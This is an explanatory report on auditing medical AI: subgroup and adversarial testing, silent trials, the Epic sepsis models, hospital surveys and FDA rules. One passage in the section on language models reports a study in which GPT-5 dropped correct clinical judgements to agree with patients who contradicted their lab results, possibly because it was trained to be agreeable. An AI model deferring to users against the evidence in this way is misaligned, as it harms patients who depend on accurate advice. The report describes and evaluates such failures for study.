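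The system had also missed a fracture whose broken ends had clearly moved apart, which a doctor would easily see. The auditors looked at heat maps, which estimate the parts of an image that most influenced the score. These highlighted the inner edge of the bone but seldom the outer edge, even where it was plainly broken. In the missed case, the displaced pieces may have lined up to look like an intact inner edge. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, because heat maps can mislead and the auditors had only one example.

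The AUROC could not have revealed these failures either. With 200 fractures and 200 healthy hips, it averages over 40,000 pairs of one broken and one healthy hip. If the program ranked one broken hip below every healthy one, 200 of those pairs would be wrong, and the AUROC would fall by only 0.005. The drop would be the same whether that fracture was a hairline crack or an obvious break.

In subgroup testing, the auditor measures performance separately for different kinds of case. Some groups are based on patients' basic details, such as age and sex. Others depend on the task and may need labelling by hand. Liu and colleagues describe a program for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which had an AUROC of 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. The program had partly learned to detect the drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so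 it performed worse on patients who had not yet been treated.

The hip-fracture program showed no such pattern by age or sex. Among the fracture types, the radiologists had a higher AUROC than the program only for subtle fractures, at 0.982 against 0.964. There were only nine of these, so the difference may be due to chance. But emergency doctors need the most help with subtle fractures, so the program should be tested on more of them.

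In adversarial testing, the auditor changes the input or looks for cases likely to make the system fail. Researchers showed this way that the position of a patient's shoulders, and the letters that mark left and right on the film, could cause errors in a program for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays. *Toward universal representations of the living* suggests a related test, in which the auditor trains a second program to predict the hospital or scanner from the first program's internal numbers. If the second program predicts well, the first may be relying on where the image came from, even if its AUROC is acceptable.

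Auditors can also search for patient groups that nobody thought to name in advance. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* develops this approach. A computer can examine far more combinations of patient characteristics than a person can, but examining more groups also increases the number on which the system will appear to perform poorly by chance.

### What 45 out of 50 shows

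Suppose an auditor tests the hip-fracture program on 50 fractures in patients with severe osteoporosis, and the program finds 45. Its sensitivity in this test is 90%, with a 95% interval from roughly 78% to 97%. The auditor can conclude that the program probably finds at least three-quarters of fractures in such patients. If the hospital requires a sensitivity of 95%, the auditor cannot tell from this result whether the program meets that standard.

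The auditor also can't conclude that the program is worse for these patients than for others. If its true sensitivity were 95.5% for everyone, it would still miss five or more of 50 fractures about 7% of the time. Across ten separate groups of 50, the chance of at least one such result would be more than half. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as hypotheses to test in a larger sample. If the program found 450 of 500 fractures, the interval would narrow to roughly 87% to 92%, and the auditor could state that the program falls short of the 95% standard.

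Results from small groups can also be falsely reassuring. The hip-fracture test included six subtrochanteric fractures, which occur just below the hip joint's bony prominences. Even if a program found all six, its true sensitivity for them could be as low as 54%. An audit report should therefore give a confidence interval with every figure, or the developer should plan a large enough test. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes both practices.

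The 50% error rate for abnormal bones comes from three errors in six cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The auditors also defined the group after noticing several errors in it, which tends to make a group look worse than it is. The result is still a good reason to collect more X-rays of patients with Paget's disease before relying on the program for them.

### Acting on the results

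A developer can respond to a failure by retraining the model with more cases of the kind it gets wrong, moving the operating point or narrowing the intended use. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can require a doctor to check certain results, exclude some patients or stop using the model. For the hip-fracture program, the auditors proposed monitoring patients with deformed bones and excluding them if further cases confirmed the problem.

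Excluding patients works only if staff can recognise those patients before using the program. A doctor may not know that a patient has Paget's disease until someone has read the X-ray. Exclusion could also deny some groups a useful tool, which Liu and colleagues warn could lead to a two-tier service.

There is no agreed pass mark for the safety of a medical AI system. A single number for all systems would make little sense, since a missed hip fracture and a missed skin rash have very different consequences. But without any standard, a hospital that has already paid for a system can find reasons to accept whatever the auditor reports. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on "hard stop" thresholds, minimum levels of performance below which staff immediately withdraw the system. A hospital could also set a threshold before the audit, such as a sensitivity of at least 90% on its own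 X-rays, which the Stanford result would not have met.

After the audit, the auditor first reports to the developer and the people who will use the system. Regulators should also hear about serious errors, even if someone caught them in time, because another hospital may not have the same safeguards. The auditor then plans a repeat audit, since later versions of the model or changes in the hospital can introduce new failures.

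There is little evidence that auditing medical AI systems improves patients' health. No published trial seems to have compared patients treated with audited and unaudited systems. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a planned review of randomised trials, which would include counting how many analysed errors or subgroups and recording how they detected harm. The review would show how often researchers look for failures, but not whether finding them helps patients.

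The hip-fracture study supports auditing only indirectly. Its most alarming result, the missed fractures at Stanford, came from an ordinary test at a second hospital, which a developer could run without the rest of the audit. The error analysis also revealed problems with abnormal bones and an obvious fracture, but these affected few patients. Still, a radiologist found them by looking closely at ten errors, a small effort compared with the harm of sending one person home with a broken hip.

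### Who should do the audit

Oakden-Rayner helped build the hip-fracture program, wrote part of the audit framework and carried out the audit herself. The team published unflattering results, so a self-audit can be honest. But the researchers reported no commercial interest in the program, and a company about to launch a product has much more to lose. Developers may also overlook a failure because they hold the assumptions that led to it.

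Liu and colleagues don't specify who should do the audit, but recommend that developers and users share the work. Developers know the model, hospital staff know what happens to patients after an alert, and few people know both. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has recommended that each imaging practice appoint a radiologist able to audit its AI systems regularly, which could be easier for a large hospital than for a clinic with two radiologists. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) reports that the college was adding audit to its practice standards.

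Other frameworks answer the question differently, or put the audit at a different stage.

| Framework | Who audits | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Medical algorithmic audit (2022) | Developers and users, preferably together | A detailed method for finding and ranking failures |
| ML4H audit process (2021) | An independent body, perhaps one that a government appoints | Technical, clinical and regulatory checks, with a standard report |
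| FUTURE-AI (2025) | Mainly guidance for developers and those who deploy AI | 30 recommendations from design to monitoring |
| ETEPAI (2026) | Ideally everyone involved | A short guide that combines 30 earlier frameworks |

The ML4H process grew out of a project that the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, began in 2018. Its use of an independent auditor is the best answer to the problem of developers judging their own systems, provided someone pays the auditor and the developer can't choose a lenient one. Oala and colleagues also recommend trial audits, in which people test a draft procedure on real systems, and they had tested their own on three.

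FUTURE-AI covers much more than audit. Lekadir and colleagues report that experts involved in the process disagreed over whether developers must systematically test systems against adversarial attacks, and whether clinical evaluation should take place at several centres or locally. They settled several disputes by changing the wording, which makes agreement easier but can leave developers unsure how much testing to do. The Stanford result supports both multicentre and local evaluation, because a good average across several hospitals can hide a poor operating point at one of them.

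Chew and Ngiam, in *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*, combine the medical algorithmic audit with other guides. They put error analysis, subgroup comparisons and adversarial attacks in the development stage, but list the "full algorithmic audit" after deployment. A hospital that followed this order literally could start using the tool on patients before anyone had put the findings together. Completing a full audit before clinical use and repeating it after deployment would be safer.

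### Auditing a language model

A language model that answers a medical question in several paragraphs has no operating point to check. The auditor must first decide what counts as an error, since two good doctors may word their advice differently or order different tests.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, based their audit on 100 cases in which doctors had asked Stanford specialists for written advice. They listed 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and three doctors rated each one for benefit and harm. A model made an error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had rated it severe.

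The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice to the letter could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so an auditor who checked only whether an answer's statements were true would have missed most of them.

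The team also calculated that doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better, but this is an easy standard to beat, because most patients who don't get an AI's advice still see a doctor.

There were thousands of long answers, too many to check by hand, so the team had other language models compare each answer with the list of actions. This automatic grader agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. But it often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it. The error rates may therefore be too high for a doctor who understands what the advice implies, though less so for a patient who follows it word for word.

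Language models also make adversarial testing more important, because small changes in wording can change their advice. Wu and colleagues wrote ten versions of each case, altering details that should have made no difference, and every model did worse on them. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) found that seven models performed almost equally well on tidy cases but very differently once the cases included irrelevant details, emotional language or contradictions. In one test, patients denied something that their laboratory results clearly showed, such as heavy drinking. GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, abandoned its judgement in nine of the 33 cases it had first got right, compared with two of 34 for DeepSeek.

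Shen and colleagues suspect that training GPT-5 to be agreeable made it accept patients' statements too readily, but they did not test this explanation. They also found that one compressed model seemed stable only because it picked up so little from the cases that its judgement rarely changed. Auditors should therefore check how much information a model picks up from a case as well as how often its judgement changes.

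Extra medical training did not reliably improve models. A small model became worse at handling contradictions after such training. *CLINIC* (2025) tested models with misspellings, distracting text and confusing abbreviations, and also found medical models less consistent than large general ones. A hospital should not assume that a medical model is safer than a general one.

Auditors can also automate some of these changes. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) describes controlled edits to more than 13,800 scan reports, such as swapping a term or leaving something out, to test the summaries that models write for patients. Because auditors know exactly what changed, they can more easily see whether the summary handles it correctly.

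### When the test itself affects the answer

The way an auditor asks a question can change the result. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives health advice directly to the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers wrote 60 scenarios and tested each under 16 conditions, such as the patient having no insurance or someone playing down the symptoms. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. In one asthma case, it recognised early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

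Playing down the symptoms strongly shifted ChatGPT's advice towards less urgent care, while race and gender had no significant effect, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). An auditor who compared only demographic groups would have missed this shift.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) challenges the 52% figure. It tested five models on 17 scenarios, presented both in the original study's fixed format and as messages like those patients write. Changing only the answer format could move a model from 0% to 100% correct on a single case. Models still appeared to fail on some of the patient-style messages, but much of this apparent failure arose when their free-text answers had to be fitted to one of a few levels of urgency.

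The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often real users get dangerous advice, though the asthma answer would be dangerous in any format. Auditors should test more than one format and have doctors read some of the original answers.

Outside auditors may also be testing a different product from the one patients use. They usually send questions through an API, because copying thousands of answers from a chat window takes too long. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, asked 50 health questions both ways. With GPT-5.3, answers in ChatGPT averaged 377 words, compared with 268 through the API, and more often included requests for further information. With GPT-5.4, such requests were more common through the API. The medical content differed only slightly, but the tests included no chat history or connected medical records, and outsiders cannot easily test at scale how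 those change the advice. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers to give researchers access to the consumer version. This would help auditors more than access to the training data.

Having a doctor check the answers for which a model reports low confidence won't catch the remaining errors if the model almost always reports high confidence. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on psychiatric cases and found that 95.6% of their confidence ratings were "high", including the ratings for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated.

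Having a doctor check every answer would be safer, but doctors can also discard good advice. In a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, 101 doctors wrote better treatment plans with AI assistance than without it. But they often left out useful recommendations the AI had made, and scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. An audit of the model's answers therefore can't show what care patients will receive, because that also depends on how doctors use them.

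## Testing a system in the hospital that will use it

A medical AI system that performs well in one hospital can perform badly in another, as the hip-fracture detector did at Stanford. To find out beforehand, a hospital has to do local validation, which means measuring the system's performance on its own patients and equipment.

A program's performance can change with a hospital's patients, equipment, records and working habits. A cancer centre treats many people whose blood counts are abnormal because of chemotherapy, and a sepsis program trained on other patients may mistake this for infection. A new scanner may produce sharper images than the one the developers used. If a laboratory files a test under a name the program doesn't recognise, the program will treat that test as missing. Rechecking patients every 15 minutes helps little if nurses enter the blood pressures at the end of a shift.

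### How many alerts will be correct

Before installing a program, a hospital can estimate what share of the program's alerts will be correct. To do this, it needs the program's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of the hospital's own patients who have the condition (the prevalence).

share correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

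The part before the division sign gives the correct alerts, and the part after it adds the false alarms to them. The table applies the formula to a program with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, in two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 4 |
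| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47% | 14% |

Nurses in the first hospital get about one false alarm for each correct alert, and nurses in the second get six. The second hospital could raise the operating point. If sensitivity then fell to 60% and specificity rose to 96%, the program would give 12 correct alerts and 39 false alarms, so 24% of its alerts would be correct. Staff would handle 51 alerts instead of 114, but the program would miss eight patients instead of four. That may be a good trade if each alert takes a nurse 20 minutes and doctors usually spot the illness anyway, but it is a bad one if the nurse only has to glance at a chart.

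The estimate also assumes that the developer's sensitivity and specificity will hold in the new hospital, which only a test there can confirm.

### From past records to live alerts

A careful hospital introduces a system in stages, because each stage can reveal faults that the earlier ones could not.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation on past records | Poor accuracy on local patients, overall or in large groups | Data that reach the live system late or in another form |
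| Silent trial | Faults in live data, and the likely number of alerts per shift | How staff will respond to alerts |
| Choice of operating point | Whether staff could handle the alerts at an acceptable sensitivity | Whether patients will benefit |
| Limited release with human review | Alerts that staff ignore, misread or receive too late | Rare harms, and patients the program never flags |
| Monitoring | Sudden faults and, more slowly, declining accuracy | Errors in cases that nobody checks |
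| Rule for switching off | Nothing new, but it settles in advance what happens after a bad result | Any fault that monitoring has missed |

Testing on past records is quick because the hospital already knows what happened to the patients. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke University's health system tests the models it develops this way. Clinicians and developers agree on performance targets before anyone builds the model. The team then measures the model's accuracy on past patients, along with the number of alerts per shift, the time each alert takes to evaluate and the cost of each false alarm. Where possible, it repeats the test on more recent patients and on patients from Duke's community hospitals. Only models that pass go on to a silent trial.

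Testing a program on past records can make it look better than it is. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 8 a.m. and the laboratory reports the result at 2 p.m. If the database files the result under 8 a.m., the test lets the program use it six hours before anyone could have seen it. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the program on live patients' data as it arrives, without showing the output to the clinicians who treat them.

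### A silent trial of kidney scans

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report how a model they had developed at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto performed in such a trial. Some infants have a kidney that swells because urine doesn't drain properly. Many recover without treatment, but others have an obstruction that needs surgery. The model estimates from ultrasound images which kidneys are obstructed. This could spare infants without an obstruction repeated scans and painful tests.

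The developers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a randomly chosen fifth of those scans, with a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. Between August and December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on 523 new scans from 150 patients, whose doctors treated them as usual without seeing the predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model classified every kidney as obstructed, which gave a specificity of zero but a sensitivity of 100%, so a test that counted only missed cases would have found no errors.

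The main cause of the model's poor performance on the new images was their file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. The team had first suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Saving the processed images as JPEGs and loading them again raised it to 0.85. Specificity was still only 32% at the preset operating point, so the model would have flagged about two-thirds of the kidneys that had no obstruction.

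The developers retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial, with 711 scans from 202 patients. This trial is a fairer test than the first, which the developers had used to repair the model. The version that used age and side had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%. It therefore caught about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys and wrongly flagged about 290 of the other 636. Only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed, so the model would work better for ruling out surgery than for recommending it.

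The evidence for some groups is much weaker. Kwong and colleagues report 100% sensitivity in girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But the second trial included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls, so the true sensitivity could be far lower.

Silent trials differ widely in length and purpose. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital of a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay. The hospital checked the model's accuracy monthly for six months, over 1,052 admissions. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team used a silent period to decide how to configure a program that reads chest X-rays. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research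 on AI in use, notes that there is no formal guidance for such trials, so a vendor who advertises one may mean two weeks or half a year. The leader of a project that is writing guidance wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. The Toronto result supports this, because the trial showed that the model flagged everyone, and it did so before any doctor had acted on the model's output.

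### Release, monitoring and switching off

After a silent trial, the hospital can release the system on one ward and have a nurse or doctor review every alert before anyone acts on it. This catches many false alarms but can't catch missed patients, because they generate no alert. To find them, someone also has to read the records of unflagged patients. In the hospital with 2% prevalence, the program leaves 886 patients unflagged and four of them have the condition, so a reviewer would read about 220 records for each missed case. A hospital that also wants to know whether alerts help patients needs a comparison group, such as the patients in Malmö for whom the program made predictions without alerting staff.

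Once the system is in general use, simple counts can reveal a sudden fault within a day. The file-format problem in Toronto would have shown up as an alert for every patient. A slow decline in performance is harder to see, partly because alerts change the outcomes used to judge them. If a program warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a doctor prevents it, the alert looks like a false alarm. With sepsis, a doubtful alert can instead end up looking correct, because it may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis.

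Before release, the hospital should set its "hard stop" threshold and decide who may switch the system off and what staff will do without it. Chance makes the threshold hard to choose. Suppose a hospital sees 20 cases of sepsis a month and will switch the program off if it catches 12 or fewer. If the true sensitivity is still 80%, chance alone will trigger the rule in about 3% of months, or at least once in about a third of years. If the true sensitivity has dropped to 60%, the rule has only a 58% chance of being triggered in any given month. Waiting for two bad months in a row would almost eliminate false triggers, but it would leave a failing program running for longer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers calling for plans to retire models, but little direct evidence of how organisations do it.

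### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, whose record software about half of American hospitals use, released a commercial sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a test of the model on 27,697 of the university hospital's own patients. The team compared the scores the model had calculated for these patients in 2018 and 2019 with what happened to them. About 7% developed sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the operating point the hospital used, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays and caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

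Epic objected that the team had not tuned the program first, as a hospital should before using it. This is a reasonable objection to the alert threshold, since a lower one would have caught more cases, but it doesn't explain the AUROC, which covers every threshold. Epic's own tests at three sites had suggested an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. That review combined three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between their results reflected real differences between hospitals, not chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

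One likely weakness was that the program used antibiotic orders as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert after the order is of little use. In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed such criticisms and that hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. For each health system, they found the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

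| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | AUROC | Specificity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. This time Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

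The differences between hospitals are still large. Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, so with equal specificity the formula would predict a higher share of correct alerts at Michigan. The share was lower because specificity had dropped from 96% to 83%. A hospital also can't rely on another's alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's score of 37, the program would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and possibly far fewer.

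Wong and colleagues suggest that the program is better at spotting infections patients arrive with than those that begin in hospital. In Atlanta, 72% of the cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Local routine also matters, because the program needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour without having had a blood count. The researchers left these patients out. If those patients are counted as missed, the program gave a usable warning for about 42% of Michigan's cases, not 60%.

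False alarms also remain a burden, because the program recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can alert staff repeatedly about one patient. They would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within 12 hours of sepsis. A hospital can silence repeats for eight hours after each alert, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

Clinicians could see the new version's alerts during the test, while the old version ran silently. Those alerts may have prompted some of the orders that define sepsis, which would inflate the new version's measured accuracy but not the old one's. The effect is probably small, because recorded sepsis was no more common than before. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital may find it hard to stop using a program its staff rely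 on, even for a test. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new one. Wong and colleagues did not study whether either version saves lives.

### Which hospitals test their tools

In a 2023 survey, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals tested more often if they developed their own models rather than getting them from their record-software vendor, if they were profitable, or if they belonged to a larger group (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

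The American Hospital Association's 2024 survey found some improvement. Of the hospitals with predictive tools, 71% had tested all or most of them for accuracy and 57% had done so for bias. But the figures were 41% and 31% among independent hospitals, compared with 76% and 62% in hospital groups. A group can have a central team test a tool once, while an independent hospital has to find the staff itself. Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive tools, so fewer patients are exposed to untested tools than these percentages suggest.

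These figures probably overstate how much careful testing hospitals do. One person answered for each hospital, and the survey did not define a minimum test, so a review of 50 charts could count the same as a study of 30,000 patients. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its tools for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias.

The questions also covered only predictive tools. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, and that the most common use of AI was drafting notes from recorded appointments. Sensitivity and specificity don't apply to a drafted note, so a hospital testing such a tool would have to compare a sample of notes with the recordings and count the errors and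 omissions that matter to care.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that inspects and accredits American healthcare providers, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. It wrote the guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals, patient groups and technology companies. The guidance recommends that a hospital ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they looked for bias, and whether they will tune or validate it on patients like the hospital's own. The hospital should also look for bias before and after installation, and monitor tools more often if they influence treatment than if they help with paperwork. It should make someone responsible for AI and report the results to its board.

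Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, and CHAI (2025) announced that it could be "flexibly interpreted" to suit each hospital's circumstances. The guidance sets no minimum sample size or pass mark, so a hospital of any size can use it, but a hospital could also follow it and still use a program that misses most cases.

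CHAI released more detailed playbooks in 2026, on subjects such as risk assessment and dealing with outside suppliers (Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Days later, in early June, the Joint Commission launched a certificate for hospitals that use AI responsibly. Certification is voluntary and open to organisations that the Joint Commission does not accredit, but it doesn't cover individual products (Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). In July, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its announcement describes committees, training and monitoring, but gives no accuracy figures for any tool. Patients can take some reassurance that the network has people whose job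 is to look for problems, but they can't conclude that its sepsis alerts work.

The guidance also asks hospitals to report AI safety problems confidentially to an independent body, so that others can learn from them. One place to send such reports is a network that the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The case for voluntary reporting is that people are more candid when they don't fear punishment. But nobody can calculate an error rate from these reports, because hospitals that look hardest for errors will report the most.

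Under a separate scheme, the American College of Radiology will assess how radiology departments govern, install and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

### Local testing or shared laboratories

Having every hospital test every tool repeats a lot of work, and small hospitals can't do all of it well. A shared laboratory could test each product once, on records from many hospitals, and publish the results. It could employ statisticians whom a rural hospital can't afford, and it would have enough records to examine small groups of patients.

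A small hospital might have 1,000 patients a year, 2% of whom develop sepsis. In a year, the program with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would give it 114 alerts, 16 of them correct. The hospital could estimate on its own that the true share of correct alerts is between 8% and 22%, which is enough to show that false alarms will be a problem. But 20 septic patients are too few for a useful estimate of the program's sensitivity, so the hospital would need help to measure missed cases.

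The first Epic model is a strong argument for shared testing. The Michigan results appeared three years after its release, when hundreds of hospitals already had it. A laboratory with records from several hospitals could probably have found the low AUROC before most of those hospitals installed the model. The second version and the Toronto model show why local testing is still necessary. A laboratory would have needed data from both Michigan and Emory to recommend an operating point of 14 for Michigan and 37 for Emory. A laboratory whose files were all JPEGs would have passed the Toronto model without discovering that it failed on PNG files.

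It therefore makes sense to divide the work between a laboratory and the hospitals. The laboratory would test each new version for overall accuracy and for performance in small patient groups. Each hospital would run a short silent trial, choose the operating point and review a sample of alerts. But a laboratory that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to be lenient. If its records come mainly from large teaching hospitals, it will have the least evidence about the rural patients whose hospitals rely on it most. Collecting those records in one place would also expose more people to the risk of a leak, for the benefit of patients elsewhere.

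Hospitals can reduce the last two problems by sharing the test instead of patient records. Wong and colleagues analysed each health system's data separately and then combined the results, so no patient data moved between sites. A small hospital could join such a network if someone else wrote the code, but it would still need a person who knows how its laboratory labels a blood count.

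## What regulators require before a medical AI system is used

Selling a medical device without the authorisation it needs is illegal in the United States, the European Union and Britain, whereas a hospital that skips a silent trial usually breaks no law. Whether a program counts as a device depends mainly on its intended use, which is largely what its maker claims it is for. A program that warns of sepsis is a device in all three places, but one that plans nurses' shifts is not, even though poor staffing can also harm patients.

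### The American routes to market

The FDA offers three main routes.

| Route | When a company uses it | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the older one |
| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | General rules and special conditions can control the risks |
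| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

Nearly all AI devices, including NAVOY, have taken the first route. This route compares a new device with an older one, so a company rarely has to show that patients do better. The maker of an image-reading program typically runs it on archived scans for which doctors have already established the right answer. The maker may also compare doctors' readings with and without the program.

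The FDA has asked for more when a program works without a specialist. In 2018 it used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The maker had first tested it on 900 patients in ten primary care practices. Companies with similar products can now apply for 510(k) clearance by comparing them with IDx-DR.

Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 would ask companies to describe their training data and report accuracy for different groups of patients. AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 financial year (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). But even final guidance doesn't bind companies, and the agency can withdraw it. On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

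A company normally needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every year. Since the end of 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a plan for later changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, how the company will test each one, and what could go wrong.

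For example, a company might plan to retrain its sepsis program every January on the previous year's patients. It could promise to test each version on 2,000 new stays from four hospitals, and to release it only if sensitivity stays above 80% overall and in patients over 85. The company could then release any version that passes without asking the FDA again, but it would need to return to the FDA to extend the program to children. A plan like this makes local retraining possible, but how well it protects patients depends on the tests the company proposed.

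### Decision support outside FDA review

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) explains how the FDA applies the law. A program is exempt only if it meets all four criteria.

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns in repeated measurements.
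2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
4. It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the program.

In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion strictly, treating a program as a device if it gave a single recommendation or a patient's risk of a particular disease. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the senator who chairs the health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions not in the statute and held back useful tools.

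The FDA published its revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 6 January 2026. A program that gives one specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the law against such a program if it meets the other criteria and only one option is clinically appropriate.

| The FDA leaves it alone | The FDA still regulates it |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the same problems within the next 24 hours |
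| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnosis | Finds the abnormalities in the image itself |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

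The FDA still regulates sepsis alerts as medical devices because of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which the agency expects to be worse when they are in a hurry. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency still supports this with a single 2004 article published by an institute of aeronautics. The objection to the citation is fair, but a doctor with ten minutes plainly has less chance to catch a mistake than one with a week.

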